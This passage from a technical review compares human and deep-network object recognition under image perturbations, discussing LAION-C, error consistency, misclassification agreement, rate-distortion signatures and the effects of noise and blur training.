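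These models differed in more than the size of their training sets. Noisy Student, for instance, learned from labels that another network had generated, while CLIP learned from text written by people. Geirhos and colleagues used a regression across the models to separate the effects. They confirmed that size mattered and found that the benefit of more data depended on the training method. Training one design on increasing amounts of the same data would provide stronger evidence.

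The average over 17 sets hides a split. The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of them:

- uniform noise, low contrast, high-pass filtering and phase scrambling;
- greyscale, false colours and power equalisation;
- rotation and the three eidolon distortions;
- photographs repainted in the style of a painting.

People did better on low-pass filtering, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In 2018, people were clearly ahead on seven perturbations. By 2021, the best models had overtaken them, at least at brief viewing times, on all seven except low-pass filtering.

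Later studies have also found the exception for blur. In 2026, Xu and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 human data, comparing people with convolutional networks, vision transformers and the vision-language models CLIP and BLIP. The models were usually more accurate than people on undistorted pictures, but people often outperformed them under strong low-pass filtering. Human accuracy also varied less across perturbations than that of any model family. Shen and colleagues likewise found the widest gap under blur.

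### LAION-C

A model can do well on noisy pictures either because it copes with unfamiliar conditions or because it has already seen many such pictures. For a network trained only on ImageNet, researchers could treat noise and blur as largely new. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that this no longer holds for models trained on huge web collections, which contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. These models' high scores on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure rather than generalisation. Geirhos and colleagues raised the same concern about CLIP in 2021. They thought CLIP had probably seen few eidolon images but more greyscale and low-contrast ones.

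Li and colleagues therefore designed six artificial perturbations that they expected to be rare on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each small tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour, using larger tiles at higher levels.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture in short, bent vertical strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the picture sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
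- **Luminance Checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 overlapping shapes.
- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

Li and colleagues applied each perturbation at five levels to 4,368 photographs in 16 categories, which made 131,040 pictures, and tested 58 vision models on them. Two multimodal models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified a sample of 48,000 pictures. In a laboratory, 19 students viewed pictures for 2.5 seconds each and gave 11,400 answers in total. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels. For the vision models, it gives the highest score among the 16 whose results Li and colleagues list by perturbation.

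| Perturbation | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% (EVA02-L) | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% (EVA02-L) | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% (EVA02-L) | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% (ViT-L) | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% (EVA-G) | 54.2% | 60.9% |
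| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% (EVA-G) | 36.5% | 38.1% |

The best models roughly matched the best person on Glitched and Vertical Lines and came within about 4 points on Mosaic. On the other three perturbations, they led by 18 to 41 points. The result also holds for a single model. EVA02-L, a vision transformer, beat the average person on all six perturbations and the best person on four. GPT-4o beat the average person on every perturbation except Mosaic and Glitched, where it scored below average.

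Older designs did far worse. A ResNet-50 averaged 19.9% over the six perturbations, compared with 67.5% for EVA-G and 47.0% for the average person. The two networks were much closer on clean ImageNet pictures, at 81.2% for the ResNet-50 and 89.8% for EVA-G.

The "best person" is an imperfect standard because some of that person's lead over the average may be luck. Each student apparently saw only two of the six perturbations, with 300 pictures of each, so about six students took each test and the best one differs from row to row. With 300 pictures, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the highest score among six equally able people would typically be about 4 points above their average by luck alone. In the table, the best person is 6 to 12 points above the average. Luck therefore matters for the close results on the first three perturbations but not for the large gaps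 on the others.

Li and colleagues also give the accuracy at each level for one large vision transformer, ViT-H, which scored 99.8% on clean pictures in the same 16 categories:

| Perturbation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 89% | 72% | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Vertical Lines | 80% | 70% | 51% | 36% | 19% |
| Glitched | 96% | 86% | 64% | 56% | 47% |
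| Luminance Checkerboard | 100% | 98% | 95% | 91% | 57% |

The halfway point between clean accuracy and chance is 53%. By linear interpolation, ViT-H's accuracy fell to 53% at level 2.5 for Mosaic, 2.9 for Vertical Lines and 4.3 for Glitched. It stayed above 53% at every level of Luminance Checkerboard. A model had the highest average accuracy on Vertical Lines, but people outperformed every model at the strongest level of that perturbation.

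### How unfamiliar was the test?

The exposure argument requires that LAION-C be less like the models' training data than ImageNet-C is. To support this, Li and colleagues searched the training data, compared scores on the two tests and measured the distance between sets of images.

They searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's perturbations and easily found pictures that looked like them. This shows that such pictures exist in the training data, but not how common they are or how much a model learned from them. Some of the new perturbations also have precedents on the web. The code for Glitched draws on a public program for making glitch effects, and people had long been making pictures out of many small photographs. The versions in LAION-C may be more extreme than anything in the training data, but a search for the old perturbations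 cannot show that.

Li and colleagues also compared the two tests using the same 16 categories. Many models had similar, high scores on ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C were lower and much more spread out. They took this as a sign that LAION-C is less familiar to the models, but it may also be harder because it removes more information. Even at level 1, Geometric Shapes covers 62% of the object and Stickers covers 66%, and both cover over 90% at level 5. People also found the pictures difficult, averaging 47% accuracy. A better comparison would match the two tests by human accuracy, as Xu and colleagues matched their perturbations, and then check whether models lose more accuracy on LAION-C.

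A training experiment partly answers this objection. Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on more than 336,000 pictures with the LAION-C perturbations and tested it again on new ones. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on Glitched. The pictures therefore still contained information that the model had not been using, plausibly because the perturbations were unfamiliar. Li and colleagues point out that the model could have learned to use clues that people ignore. Even after this training, it reached only 14.3% at level 5 of Stickers, so most of those pictures may be impossible to classify. The starting scores for two perturbations are unclear. For Geometric Shapes, one table in the paper gives 64.4%, while the level-by-level scores in another average 12.3%, and the two tables are also inconsistent for Stickers.

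For a numerical measure of unfamiliarity, Li and colleagues calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from LAION to each test. A trained network converts every picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the FID compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these features in two sets of pictures:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance between identical distributions is 0. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, which suggests that LAION-C is less like the training data than ImageNet-C is.

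However, the FID describes whole collections, and a model can learn from a small part of one. If one in every 1,000 LAION pictures were a photographic mosaic, the mosaics would hardly change the collection's mean or covariance, yet there would be 400,000 of them, more than all the pictures in the training experiment. Another complication is that a CLIP model computed the features. If CLIP had learned to ignore blur, it would place blurred pictures close to clean ones, whether it had learned this from blurred examples or by generalising.

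Together, the three kinds of evidence make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, but they don't show how much of the success on ImageNet-C comes from exposure. To find out, researchers could train the same model twice on web data, once with the blurred and noisy pictures removed, and compare the two severity curves.

Existing results suggest that exposure is only part of the explanation. Blur is common in photographs, yet people still recognise blurred images better than models do, possibly because pictures on the web are rarely as blurred as the strongest levels in these tests. In 2021 the best models beat people on eidolon images, even though the models had probably seldom seen such images. Models also did well on LAION-C without training on its perturbations, which suggests some real generalisation.

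That conclusion is less certain for Geometric Shapes and Stickers, two of the perturbations on which the models lead by a wide margin. The EVA models learned partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures, so they had practised with missing content, though not with shapes or stickers. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may explain the advantage. It cannot be the whole explanation, because in their tests BEiT-v2-L, which also learned from pictures with hidden parts, reached 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes. Models may also have inferred the object from the visible background, which would raise their accuracy even if they had not recognised the object itself.

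### Models released since

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro appear to be the newest general-purpose models with a published human comparison on object recognition across several severities. The reanalysis by Xu and colleagues appeared in 2026 but used older models. There seems to be no such comparison for models released in 2026.

The benchmark *DistortBench* (2026) asked vision-language models and three people to choose the type of perturbation in a picture, such as blur or noise, rather than name the object. By majority vote, the people identified Gaussian blur every time but white noise in only 37.5% of cases. These scores are weak evidence of when recognition fails, because someone can easily recognise a dog in a noisy picture and still give the noise the wrong name. The samples are also small, with only seven pictures for blur, and people with a true accuracy of 65% would get all seven right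 about 5% of the time.

The pictures and human answers from 2021 are public, as are the LAION-C pictures, so a laboratory could compare a new model with the old human results without recruiting anyone. But developers who collect training pictures from the web may unknowingly include copies of these test pictures, even though Li and colleagues ask them not to train on LAION-C. It would then be unclear whether a new model's high score came from exposure during training, which is the question LAION-C was meant to settle.

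## Do people and machines make the same errors?

Two observers can have the same threshold and still fail on different pictures. Suppose a person and a model each miss 30 of 100 noisy photographs. They may miss the same 30, or the model may recognise every picture the person misses and miss 30 others. Either way, both have an accuracy of 70%, so their severity curves would look the same. But if they recognised objects in the same way, they should tend to miss the same pictures.

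If the errors of these two observers were unrelated, they would still share about nine of them by chance (30% of 30). A useful measure therefore has to count only the agreement beyond what chance would produce.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed such a measure and called it error consistency. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure how well two raters agree:

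κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the proportion of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the proportion expected from the observers' accuracies if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 1 means the two are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures, 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

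In an invented example, a person and a model classify the same 100 pictures:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 61 | 19 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 61 + 11 = 72 pictures, so observed agreement is 0.72. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 for both being right plus 0.2 × 0.3 for both being wrong, or 0.62. This gives κ = 0.10 / 0.38, or about 0.26.

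Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more concrete way to read this number. They treat the model as if it copied the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and gave unrelated results on the rest. If the two have the same accuracy, κ equals the share copied. If their accuracies differ, the mismatch also affects κ. In the example, the model would have to copy 31% of the person's results to produce a κ of 0.26.

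A κ near zero is good evidence that two observers work differently, provided both make enough errors to compare. A high κ is weaker evidence that they work alike, because different methods can give the same results. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same list. Two observers may also share errors because nobody can make out the object in some pictures.

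### Severity and sample size

Error consistency is least informative at the two ends of a sweep. Near the clean end, observers make so few errors that a single picture can change κ by about 0.5. If two observers each miss two of 100 pictures, κ is 1 when they miss the same two, 0.49 when they share one, and slightly below 0 when they share none. If only one observer makes errors, κ is 0, and if neither does, it is undefined. At the most severe end, both observers are guessing, so their correct answers coincide only by chance and κ falls to about 0, even between two people.

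At intermediate severities, a difference in accuracy limits how high error consistency (κ) can go. If a person is right on 50% of the pictures and a model on 95%, κ is only 0.10 even when the person misses every picture that the model misses. A model that is much more accurate than people will therefore have a low error consistency with them, and this alone doesn't show that it recognizes pictures differently.

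A tester also has to calculate κ separately at each severity. Suppose two observers make unrelated errors, and each is right on 95% of mildly perturbed pictures and 15% of heavily perturbed ones. At either severity, κ is 0. If the tester pools equal numbers of both kinds, each observer is right 55% of the time, expected agreement is 0.505, observed agreement is 0.825 and κ is 0.65. This value reflects only that both observers do worse on heavily perturbed pictures, which their accuracy curves already showed.

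Small samples also make κ unreliable. If the person and the model in the first example had shared nine errors instead of eleven, with the same accuracies, κ would have been 0.16 instead of 0.26. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.47 for the original example. Klein and colleagues calculate such intervals with the bootstrap, drawing pictures at random and keeping both observers' answers to each picture together. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, and wider when the observers were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With few pictures and extreme accuracies, the estimates were also too low on average, because some random draws contained no errors by one observer and so gave a κ of 0.

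Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%, to keep the interval for κ narrow. They also recommend that people be right on half the pictures, because κ then equals the share of copied results whatever the model's accuracy. These accuracy targets conflict, so a tester has to decide whether a narrow interval or a simple interpretation matters more. Even when people are right on half the pictures, κ is still limited, since a model that is right on 95% of them cannot copy many of a person's errors.

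### Networks that agree with each other

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) compared people with 16 convolutional networks on silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with one another even more, despite their different designs. κ between people and networks was close to zero on the line drawings and the combined pictures, and higher on the silhouettes.

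The 2021 study extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of altered pictures. Geirhos and colleagues calculated κ for each person at each severity and then averaged, leaving out unperturbed pictures as well as the levels at which people were close to guessing. These are some of the averages:

| Model | Accuracy | Raw agreement with people | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
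| CLIP | 70.8% | 0.758 | 0.281 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101x1) | 67.2% | 0.733 | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 0.665 | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 0.764 | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 43.4% | 0.597 | 0.165 |

Noisy Student had the highest accuracy and the highest raw agreement of all 52 models, yet its error consistency was about the same as AlexNet's. It agreed with people mostly because both were usually right. People agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. Klein and colleagues put the difference between people and machines at roughly 0.2.

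The size of CLIP's training set could not fully explain its lead, since Noisy Student's was comparable. To test whether better labels were the reason, Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel the ImageNet pictures and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this brought no strong improvement on any measure. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of its vision transformer also did poorly. They concluded that CLIP's training method and design had an effect together that neither had alone.

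The averages again combine two different patterns. On the 12 sets where the best models were more accurate than people, more robust models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because the highest κ a model could reach rises as its accuracy gets closer to that of people. Greater accuracy narrows that gap where people are ahead and widens it where models are ahead.

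The same study provides a test of the claim by RichardWebster and colleagues that training data influence a model's behaviour more than its design does. Geirhos and colleagues compared an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with three other networks. Two had a different design and the same training pictures, and one had the same design but had trained on pictures with artificially altered textures. The table shows the error consistency between each of them and the ResNet-50:

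| Test pictures | VGG-16, same data | Vision transformer (ViT-S), same data | ResNet-50, altered textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Photographs in the style of a painting | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Shape-texture conflict | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Changing the training data made more difference than changing the design on every set, though it made hardly any difference on silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks trained on the same pictures find the same shortcuts, clues that work in the training set but fail elsewhere. A network limited to patches of nine by nine pixels agreed much less with the ResNet-50 on most sets, which suggests that a sufficiently restrictive design matters too. However, altering the textures changed the data drastically and may also have changed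 the network's accuracy on some sets, which would lower κ by itself.

Klein and colleagues later recalculated the human comparison with confidence intervals and confirmed that people agree more with one another than with models. The order of the models was less certain, because each model's interval overlapped with its neighbours' intervals. They then compared the original ranking with 10,000 resampled ones using Kendall's τ, the proportion of pairs in the same order minus the proportion in reversed order. The average τ was 0.88, which by definition means that a pair of models has a 94% chance of keeping its order, not 88% as Klein and colleagues state. The broad ranking is fairly stable, but the order of close neighbours means little. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten models by error consistency could have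 been second.

### Which wrong answer?

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so it can miss the tendency of the networks tested in 2018 to favour a few categories under noise. As an extreme example, in a test with ten pictures in each of 16 categories, a network that always answered "bottle" would be right only on the ten bottles. A person who recognised 30% of the pictures in every category would be right on three of those ten, exactly the number expected by chance, so κ would be 0. A network that guessed at random would also have a κ of about 0, although its wrong answers would be spread across all the categories.

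Xu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, misclassification agreement. It measures whether two observers give the same wrong label, using only the pictures that both get wrong. The formula is the same as for κ, but observed agreement is now the proportion of these pictures with matching labels, and expected agreement depends on how often each observer uses each label.

The person and the model in the first example were both wrong on 11 pictures. Suppose that they gave these labels:

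| | Cat | Dog | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Model | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Chance agreement would be (5 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 2) / 11², or 0.37. If the two observers gave the same label on seven of the 11 pictures, observed agreement is 0.64 and misclassification agreement is 0.42. An observer that always said "cat" would gain nothing by doing so, because chance agreement would rise to match. The measure's weakness is its small sample, here only 11 of the original 100 pictures.

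Xu and colleagues found that under strongly reduced contrast, people agreed closely about which pictures were too hard but rarely gave the same wrong answer. Error consistency among people was similar under moderate uniform noise and moderate blur, but people gave the same wrong label far more often under noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that some perturbations create "false leads", which make an object look like one particular other thing.

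### Thirty-one models at two levels of difficulty

Xu and colleagues used both measures to compare people with 13 convolutional networks, nine models they classed as vision transformers, and nine vision-language models (BLIP and versions of CLIP). They made the comparisons separately for perturbations that lower human accuracy moderately (the near group) and those that lower it more (the far group). Within each group, they divided a model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another, so a score of 1 means that the model agrees with a person as well as another person does.

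In the near group, the errors of vision-language models and convolutional networks were more human-like than those of transformers. In the far group, the errors of transformers and vision-language models were about equally human-like, and more so than those of convolutional networks, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero under strong blur and noise. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

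In the introduction, Xu and colleagues give the opposite order, with transformers ahead of convolutional networks in the near group and behind them in the far group. This is almost certainly a slip, because their statistical tests and plots show convolutional networks ahead in the near group, and the abstract and discussion are consistent with this. The paper has no table of the scores behind the ranking, so the tests and plots are the best evidence for it.

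Xu and colleagues think the reversal reflects the features each kind of network uses. Convolutional networks depend heavily on texture, which mild perturbations leave partly intact and severe ones destroy. But differences in accuracy could produce a similar reversal. Transformers were often more accurate than people on easy pictures, which limits their κ in the near group. A convolutional network close to guessing under heavy noise also has a low maximum κ in the far group. A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing the models at severities where they are equally accurate.

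The families differed in training data as well as design. The convolutional networks had all trained on ImageNet, whereas the vision-language models had trained on far larger collections of pictures with text, so their advantage may come from the data. One of the nine models classed as transformers, EfficientNet, is a convolutional network. The tests compared 31 models, but only four people had seen each condition. The significance levels for the differences between model families don't account for the chance that four other people would have made different errors.

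People's errors also changed with difficulty. In the near group, people tended to fail on the same pictures, probably ones that were somewhat ambiguous to begin with. As perturbations became more severe, their errors had less in common. Xu and colleagues found that the overall pattern of confusions between categories was much more similar across conditions of similar difficulty than across conditions with the same type of perturbation. This is a reason to match difficulty when comparing errors, as well as when comparing accuracy.

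### Confusions as a trade-off between information and error

The preprint *Rate-Distortion Signatures of Generalization and Information Trade-off* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) takes a different approach to the pattern of wrong answers by treating an observer as a communication channel, where the true category is the input and the answer is the output. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes how much information a channel must carry to keep the average cost of its errors below a given level. The "rate" is the amount of information, and the "distortion" is the average cost of the errors, not the perturbation of the picture.

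The analysis starts from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the observer gave each answer to each true category. From this, Caglar and colleagues estimate a cost ρ(x, y) for every possible confusion. If an observer often calls cats dogs but never calls them trucks, the first error gets a low cost and the second a high one. They then calculate a series of ideal channels

q(y | x) ∝ q(y) exp(−λρ(x, y))

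where q(y | x) is the probability of answering y when the true category is x, and q(y) is the overall frequency of the answer y. A small λ allows costly errors and a large λ suppresses them. Each value of λ gives one pair of numbers, the information transmitted and the average cost, and together these points form a curve.

Caglar and colleagues summarise the curve with two numbers: the median of its local slopes, which they call the slope, and the variance of those slopes, which they call the curvature. Suppose there are two equally common categories and every error carries a penalty of 1. The ideal channel then needs 0.12 bits per picture for an error rate of 30%, 0.28 bits for 20%, 0.53 bits for 10% and 1 bit for none. The first reduction of 10 percentage points takes 0.16 extra bits, the second 0.25 and the third 0.47. Dividing each by 0.1 gives local slopes of about 1.6, 2.5 and 4.7 in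 size, so the slope is 2.5 and the curvature is 1.7. A steep slope means that reducing errors takes a lot of extra information, and high curvature means that this amount changes greatly along the curve. Neither number is the slope of a psychometric function, and the curvature, although also written κ, is unrelated to Cohen's kappa.

Caglar and colleagues applied this method to the human and model data from 2018 and 2021. Three standard convolutional networks (VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet) had median accuracy within two percentage points of people's, but their slope and curvature were about twice the human values. CLIP's accuracy did not differ reliably from people's either, but its slope was 1.4 times the human value and its curvature 1.9 times. The analysis can therefore detect differences in the pattern of errors that accuracy does not show.

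Caglar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people make smoother trade-offs, while modern networks are steeper and more brittle even at the same accuracy. Their results for individual models are more mixed. Two large vision transformers, Noisy Student and the largest version of SimCLR did not differ reliably from people in slope or curvature, and all four were more accurate than people, by 8 to 12 percentage points. Greater accuracy generally went with lower slope and curvature, so Caglar and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusted for accuracy. After the adjustment, every family of models had a higher slope and curvature than people. The general claim therefore depends on the regression having the right form, particularly for models much more accurate than people.

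Networks trained on a mixture of picture perturbations were about 18 percentage points more accurate than people. Their slope was not reliably different from the human slope, but their curvature was about 30% lower. By this measure, their accuracy changed less abruptly with severity than people's did, so greater robustness did not coincide with greater similarity to people.

"Brittle" is also a strong word for what the main analysis measures. Each curve is derived from the confusions at a single severity and describes what ideal channels with the same costs would do, so it doesn't show the model getting worse as noise increases. A separate analysis of uniform noise is closer to a sweep, because Caglar and colleagues measured how steeply the probability of a confusion fell with its estimated cost at each noise level. This slope changed gradually for people and more sharply for standard convolutional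 networks.

The estimates also depend on technical choices. In rate-distortion theory, λ determines the slope at each point of the curve, so the median slope depends partly on which values of λ the researchers include. Caglar and colleagues say this choice needs further testing. Confusion matrices for 16 categories are also sparse. A model that gets 70% of 160 pictures right makes only 48 errors, spread over 240 possible confusions, so the cost estimates depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. The human matrices appear to combine the answers of everyone who saw a condition. If four people each make a few different confusions, their combined matrix will look smoother than any one person's, which could exaggerate the contrast with a single network. Combining the answers of four networks in the same way would test this.

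Rate-distortion analysis and error consistency can give very different results for the same model. CLIP had the highest error consistency with people of the 52 models tested in 2021, yet its slope and curvature differed reliably from people's. Noisy Student had one of the lowest error consistencies, but its slope and curvature did not differ reliably from people's. The results can differ because the rate-distortion analysis uses a confusion matrix, which doesn't record which picture produced which answer. For example, a model and a person can each mistake one in ten cat pictures for a dog without ever making that mistake on the same picture.

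## Which visual information do models depend on?

Error patterns show that people and models recognise objects differently, but not which visual information each uses. Perturbations can help identify that information, because many of them remove a known kind. Blur removes fine detail, a high-pass filter removes coarse shapes, and greyscale conversion removes colour. An observer that fails as soon as a little fine detail is gone probably relied on that detail.

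A failure point only suggests a mechanism, because the same point can fit several. In the filtering experiment by De Cesarei and colleagues, the networks needed finer detail than people did to reach 80% correct. Their early layers may have hardly registered coarse shapes. Or the coarse shapes may have reached the upper layers, but a final layer trained only on clean pictures misclassified them. A tester can check this by keeping the rest of the network fixed and training a new final layer on blurred pictures. If accuracy recovers, the information was already reaching the final layer. Retraining the whole network would instead test whether the design can use coarse shapes at all.

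### Noise thresholds before and after training

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, ran full sweeps with two kinds of noise on 20 people and eight networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-152. In pixel noise, every pixel gets its own random value. In phase-scrambled noise, neighbouring pixels are related, so the noise forms cloudy patches with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as a photograph. The researchers measured severity by the share of signal in the mixture, which is 1 for a clean picture and 0 for pure noise. These are the shares at which observers chose the right one of 16 categories half the time, so lower is better:

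| Observer | Pixel noise | Phase-scrambled noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

The networks needed about twice as much signal as people in pixel noise. People did better in pixel noise than in cloudy noise, while the networks showed the reverse, and this reversal is more informative than the size of the gap. Averaging over neighbouring pixels cancels much of the pixel noise, because its random values are unrelated, but leaves the cloudy patches in place. An observer that pools information over an area should therefore do better in pixel noise, as people did. A general weakness in noise would have raised the networks' thresholds in both noises without reversing their order.

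Jang and colleagues then trained VGG-19 on noisy pictures. Training at a single severe level lowered the threshold but made the network worse on clean pictures. Mixing clean and noisy pictures avoided this loss, and worked best when the noisy ones had a signal share of 0.2. At 0.1, the task was too hard for the network to learn well. A version trained on clean pictures and both kinds of noise had lower thresholds than any of the 20 people, and like them it did better in pixel noise than in the other kind. The network's design therefore allowed it to cope with pixel noise, but training on clean pictures alone had not produced that ability.

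A network could show a similar order of thresholds to people and still recognize objects differently, so Jang and colleagues also measured a threshold for each of 800 pictures. Twenty people watched each picture emerge slowly from pixel noise and stopped it when they could name the object. The noise-trained network's thresholds correlated with theirs at 0.53, compared with 0.24 for a standard network. The standard network was given equally long extra training on the same 16 categories, but only with clean pictures, so practice with the categories can't explain the improvement. The noise-trained network's thresholds still accounted for only 28% of the variation between pictures, while random halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, so much of what makes a noisy picture hard for people remained unexplained.

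The researchers also located the change within the network by comparing each layer's responses to clean and noisy versions of a picture. In the first few layers, noise disturbed the standard and the trained network about equally. From the fourth layer on, the two networks diverged, with pixel noise disturbing the trained one less at each successive layer. This rules out the simplest explanation, that a filter at the input smooths the noise away.

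### When does the gain transfer?

If training on one perturbation helps a network recognise objects only under that perturbation, the gain reveals little about what information the network uses in general. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on one perturbation and tested them on others, and Jang and colleagues describe the networks' generalisation as extremely poor. Even training on one type of noise barely helped with another, such as salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

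Later experiments found more transfer. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight convolutional networks with no blur, weak blur or strong blur. The weak-blur training imitated how blurred an object typically is just before a person looks at it, so 69% of the pictures stayed clear. The strong-blur training used five levels equally often, from no blur to a standard deviation of 8 pixels. Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) compared blur, noise and simulated weather as training for AlexNet and VGG-19 in a conference abstract, *Better Models Through Worse Images*.

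| Training pictures | Performance improved on | Little gain, or a loss, on | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Pixel noise, salt-and-pepper noise | Phase-scrambled noise | Jang and colleagues |
| Phase-scrambled noise | The same noise, high-pass filtering | Pixel noise; a loss on low-pass filtering | Jang and colleagues |
| Both noises | Both noises, salt-and-pepper noise, high-pass filtering, photographs of vehicles in bad weather | Low-pass filtering | Jang and colleagues |
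| Strong blur | Several kinds of blur and pixel noise, JPEG compression, elastic distortion | Contrast, saturation, brightness, spatter, fog, frost, snow | Jang and Tong |
| Gaussian or uniform noise | Noise, and blur to a modest degree | | Parde and colleagues |
| Snow, fog and rain | Blur and noise, but less than after the other training | | Parde and colleagues |

The transfer from blur to noise is the most striking, since blurred and noisy pictures look nothing alike. To find the reason, Jang and Tong showed their networks striped patterns of varying fineness. Units in the strong-blur networks responded most to much coarser stripes than units in the standard networks did. Pixel noise hides fine detail in a photograph more than coarse shapes, so it impairs a network less if the network relies on coarse shapes. This would also explain the failures, since relying on coarse shapes would not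 help when lower contrast weakens coarse and fine patterns alike, or when fog adds coarse patches of its own.

The tests on degraded pictures were short sweeps over the five severity levels of ImageNet-C. Jang and Tong report significant gains on 14 of 19 perturbations, but they also name seven on which strong blur training did not help. Those numbers add up to more than 19, so the 14 presumably include gains from weak blur training. Three vision transformers also became more robust overall after blur training, so the effect doesn't depend on convolution.

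Blur training also made the networks rely more on shape. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the strong-blur networks chose the shape more than 60% of the time, and people chose it even more often. The test doesn't vary the strength of either cue, so it doesn't show how much of either one a network needs.

A network can also lose the ability to use coarse information. In earlier work that Jang and Tong describe, networks trained on pictures that went gradually from blurry to clear could recognise blurred objects at first, but quickly lost this ability once they learned to use the finer detail in the clear pictures. A network can therefore fail under blur because its training pictures made fine detail more useful, rather than because it could never have used coarse information.

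Severity during training also matters. In experiments by Parde and colleagues, training with weather brought smaller gains than training with noise, but training with mild noise brought gains about as small. They infer that robustness comes from strong degradation. The weather result alone would not support this, because the tests used only blur and noise, so only the noise-trained networks were tested on the perturbation they had trained with. The mild-noise result is better evidence, since those networks were also tested on noise and still did poorly. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

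Transfer seems most likely when the training perturbation is severe and when it and the test perturbation spoil the same kind of detail. The 2018 failures don't fit this rule well, because pixel noise and salt-and-pepper noise spoil similar detail. The studies used different networks and training procedures, so a direct test would apply both procedures to the same network.

### Practice in people and networks

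People also become more robust with practice. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, trained 20 people and six convolutional networks on the same 800 noisy pictures, then tested them on new ones. Both groups improved. The trained networks had lower thresholds than people had before practice, but did not differ significantly from people after practice. Noise-trained networks may therefore have outperformed people in 2021 partly because they were compared with people who had not practised.

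The second experiment tested whether the observers had learned a general skill of ignoring the noise, which should help with any object, or had learned how particular objects look in noise. Two groups of 16 people practised on eight categories of animals or eight categories of inanimate objects, such as teapots and jeeps, and then took a test with all 16 categories. Both groups improved significantly only on the categories they had practised. The evidence is stronger for the animal group, in which all 16 people improved. In the inanimate group, 13 of 16 improved, and the difference between practised and unpractised categories was only marginally significant.

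Unlike people, standard networks trained on animals also had lower thresholds for inanimate objects, though the improvement was smaller than for animals. Jang and Tong suspected that people had already learned to cope with noise in general by seeing objects through rain, snow and dust. They therefore gave the networks extra training on all 16 categories in moderate noise, until the networks were as accurate as people had been before practice. Training in severe noise on half the categories then improved the networks on those categories alone, as it had with people. An analysis of VGG-19 suggests why. In the standard network, the gain across categories arose in the lower layers, but the upper layers kept it only for the trained categories.

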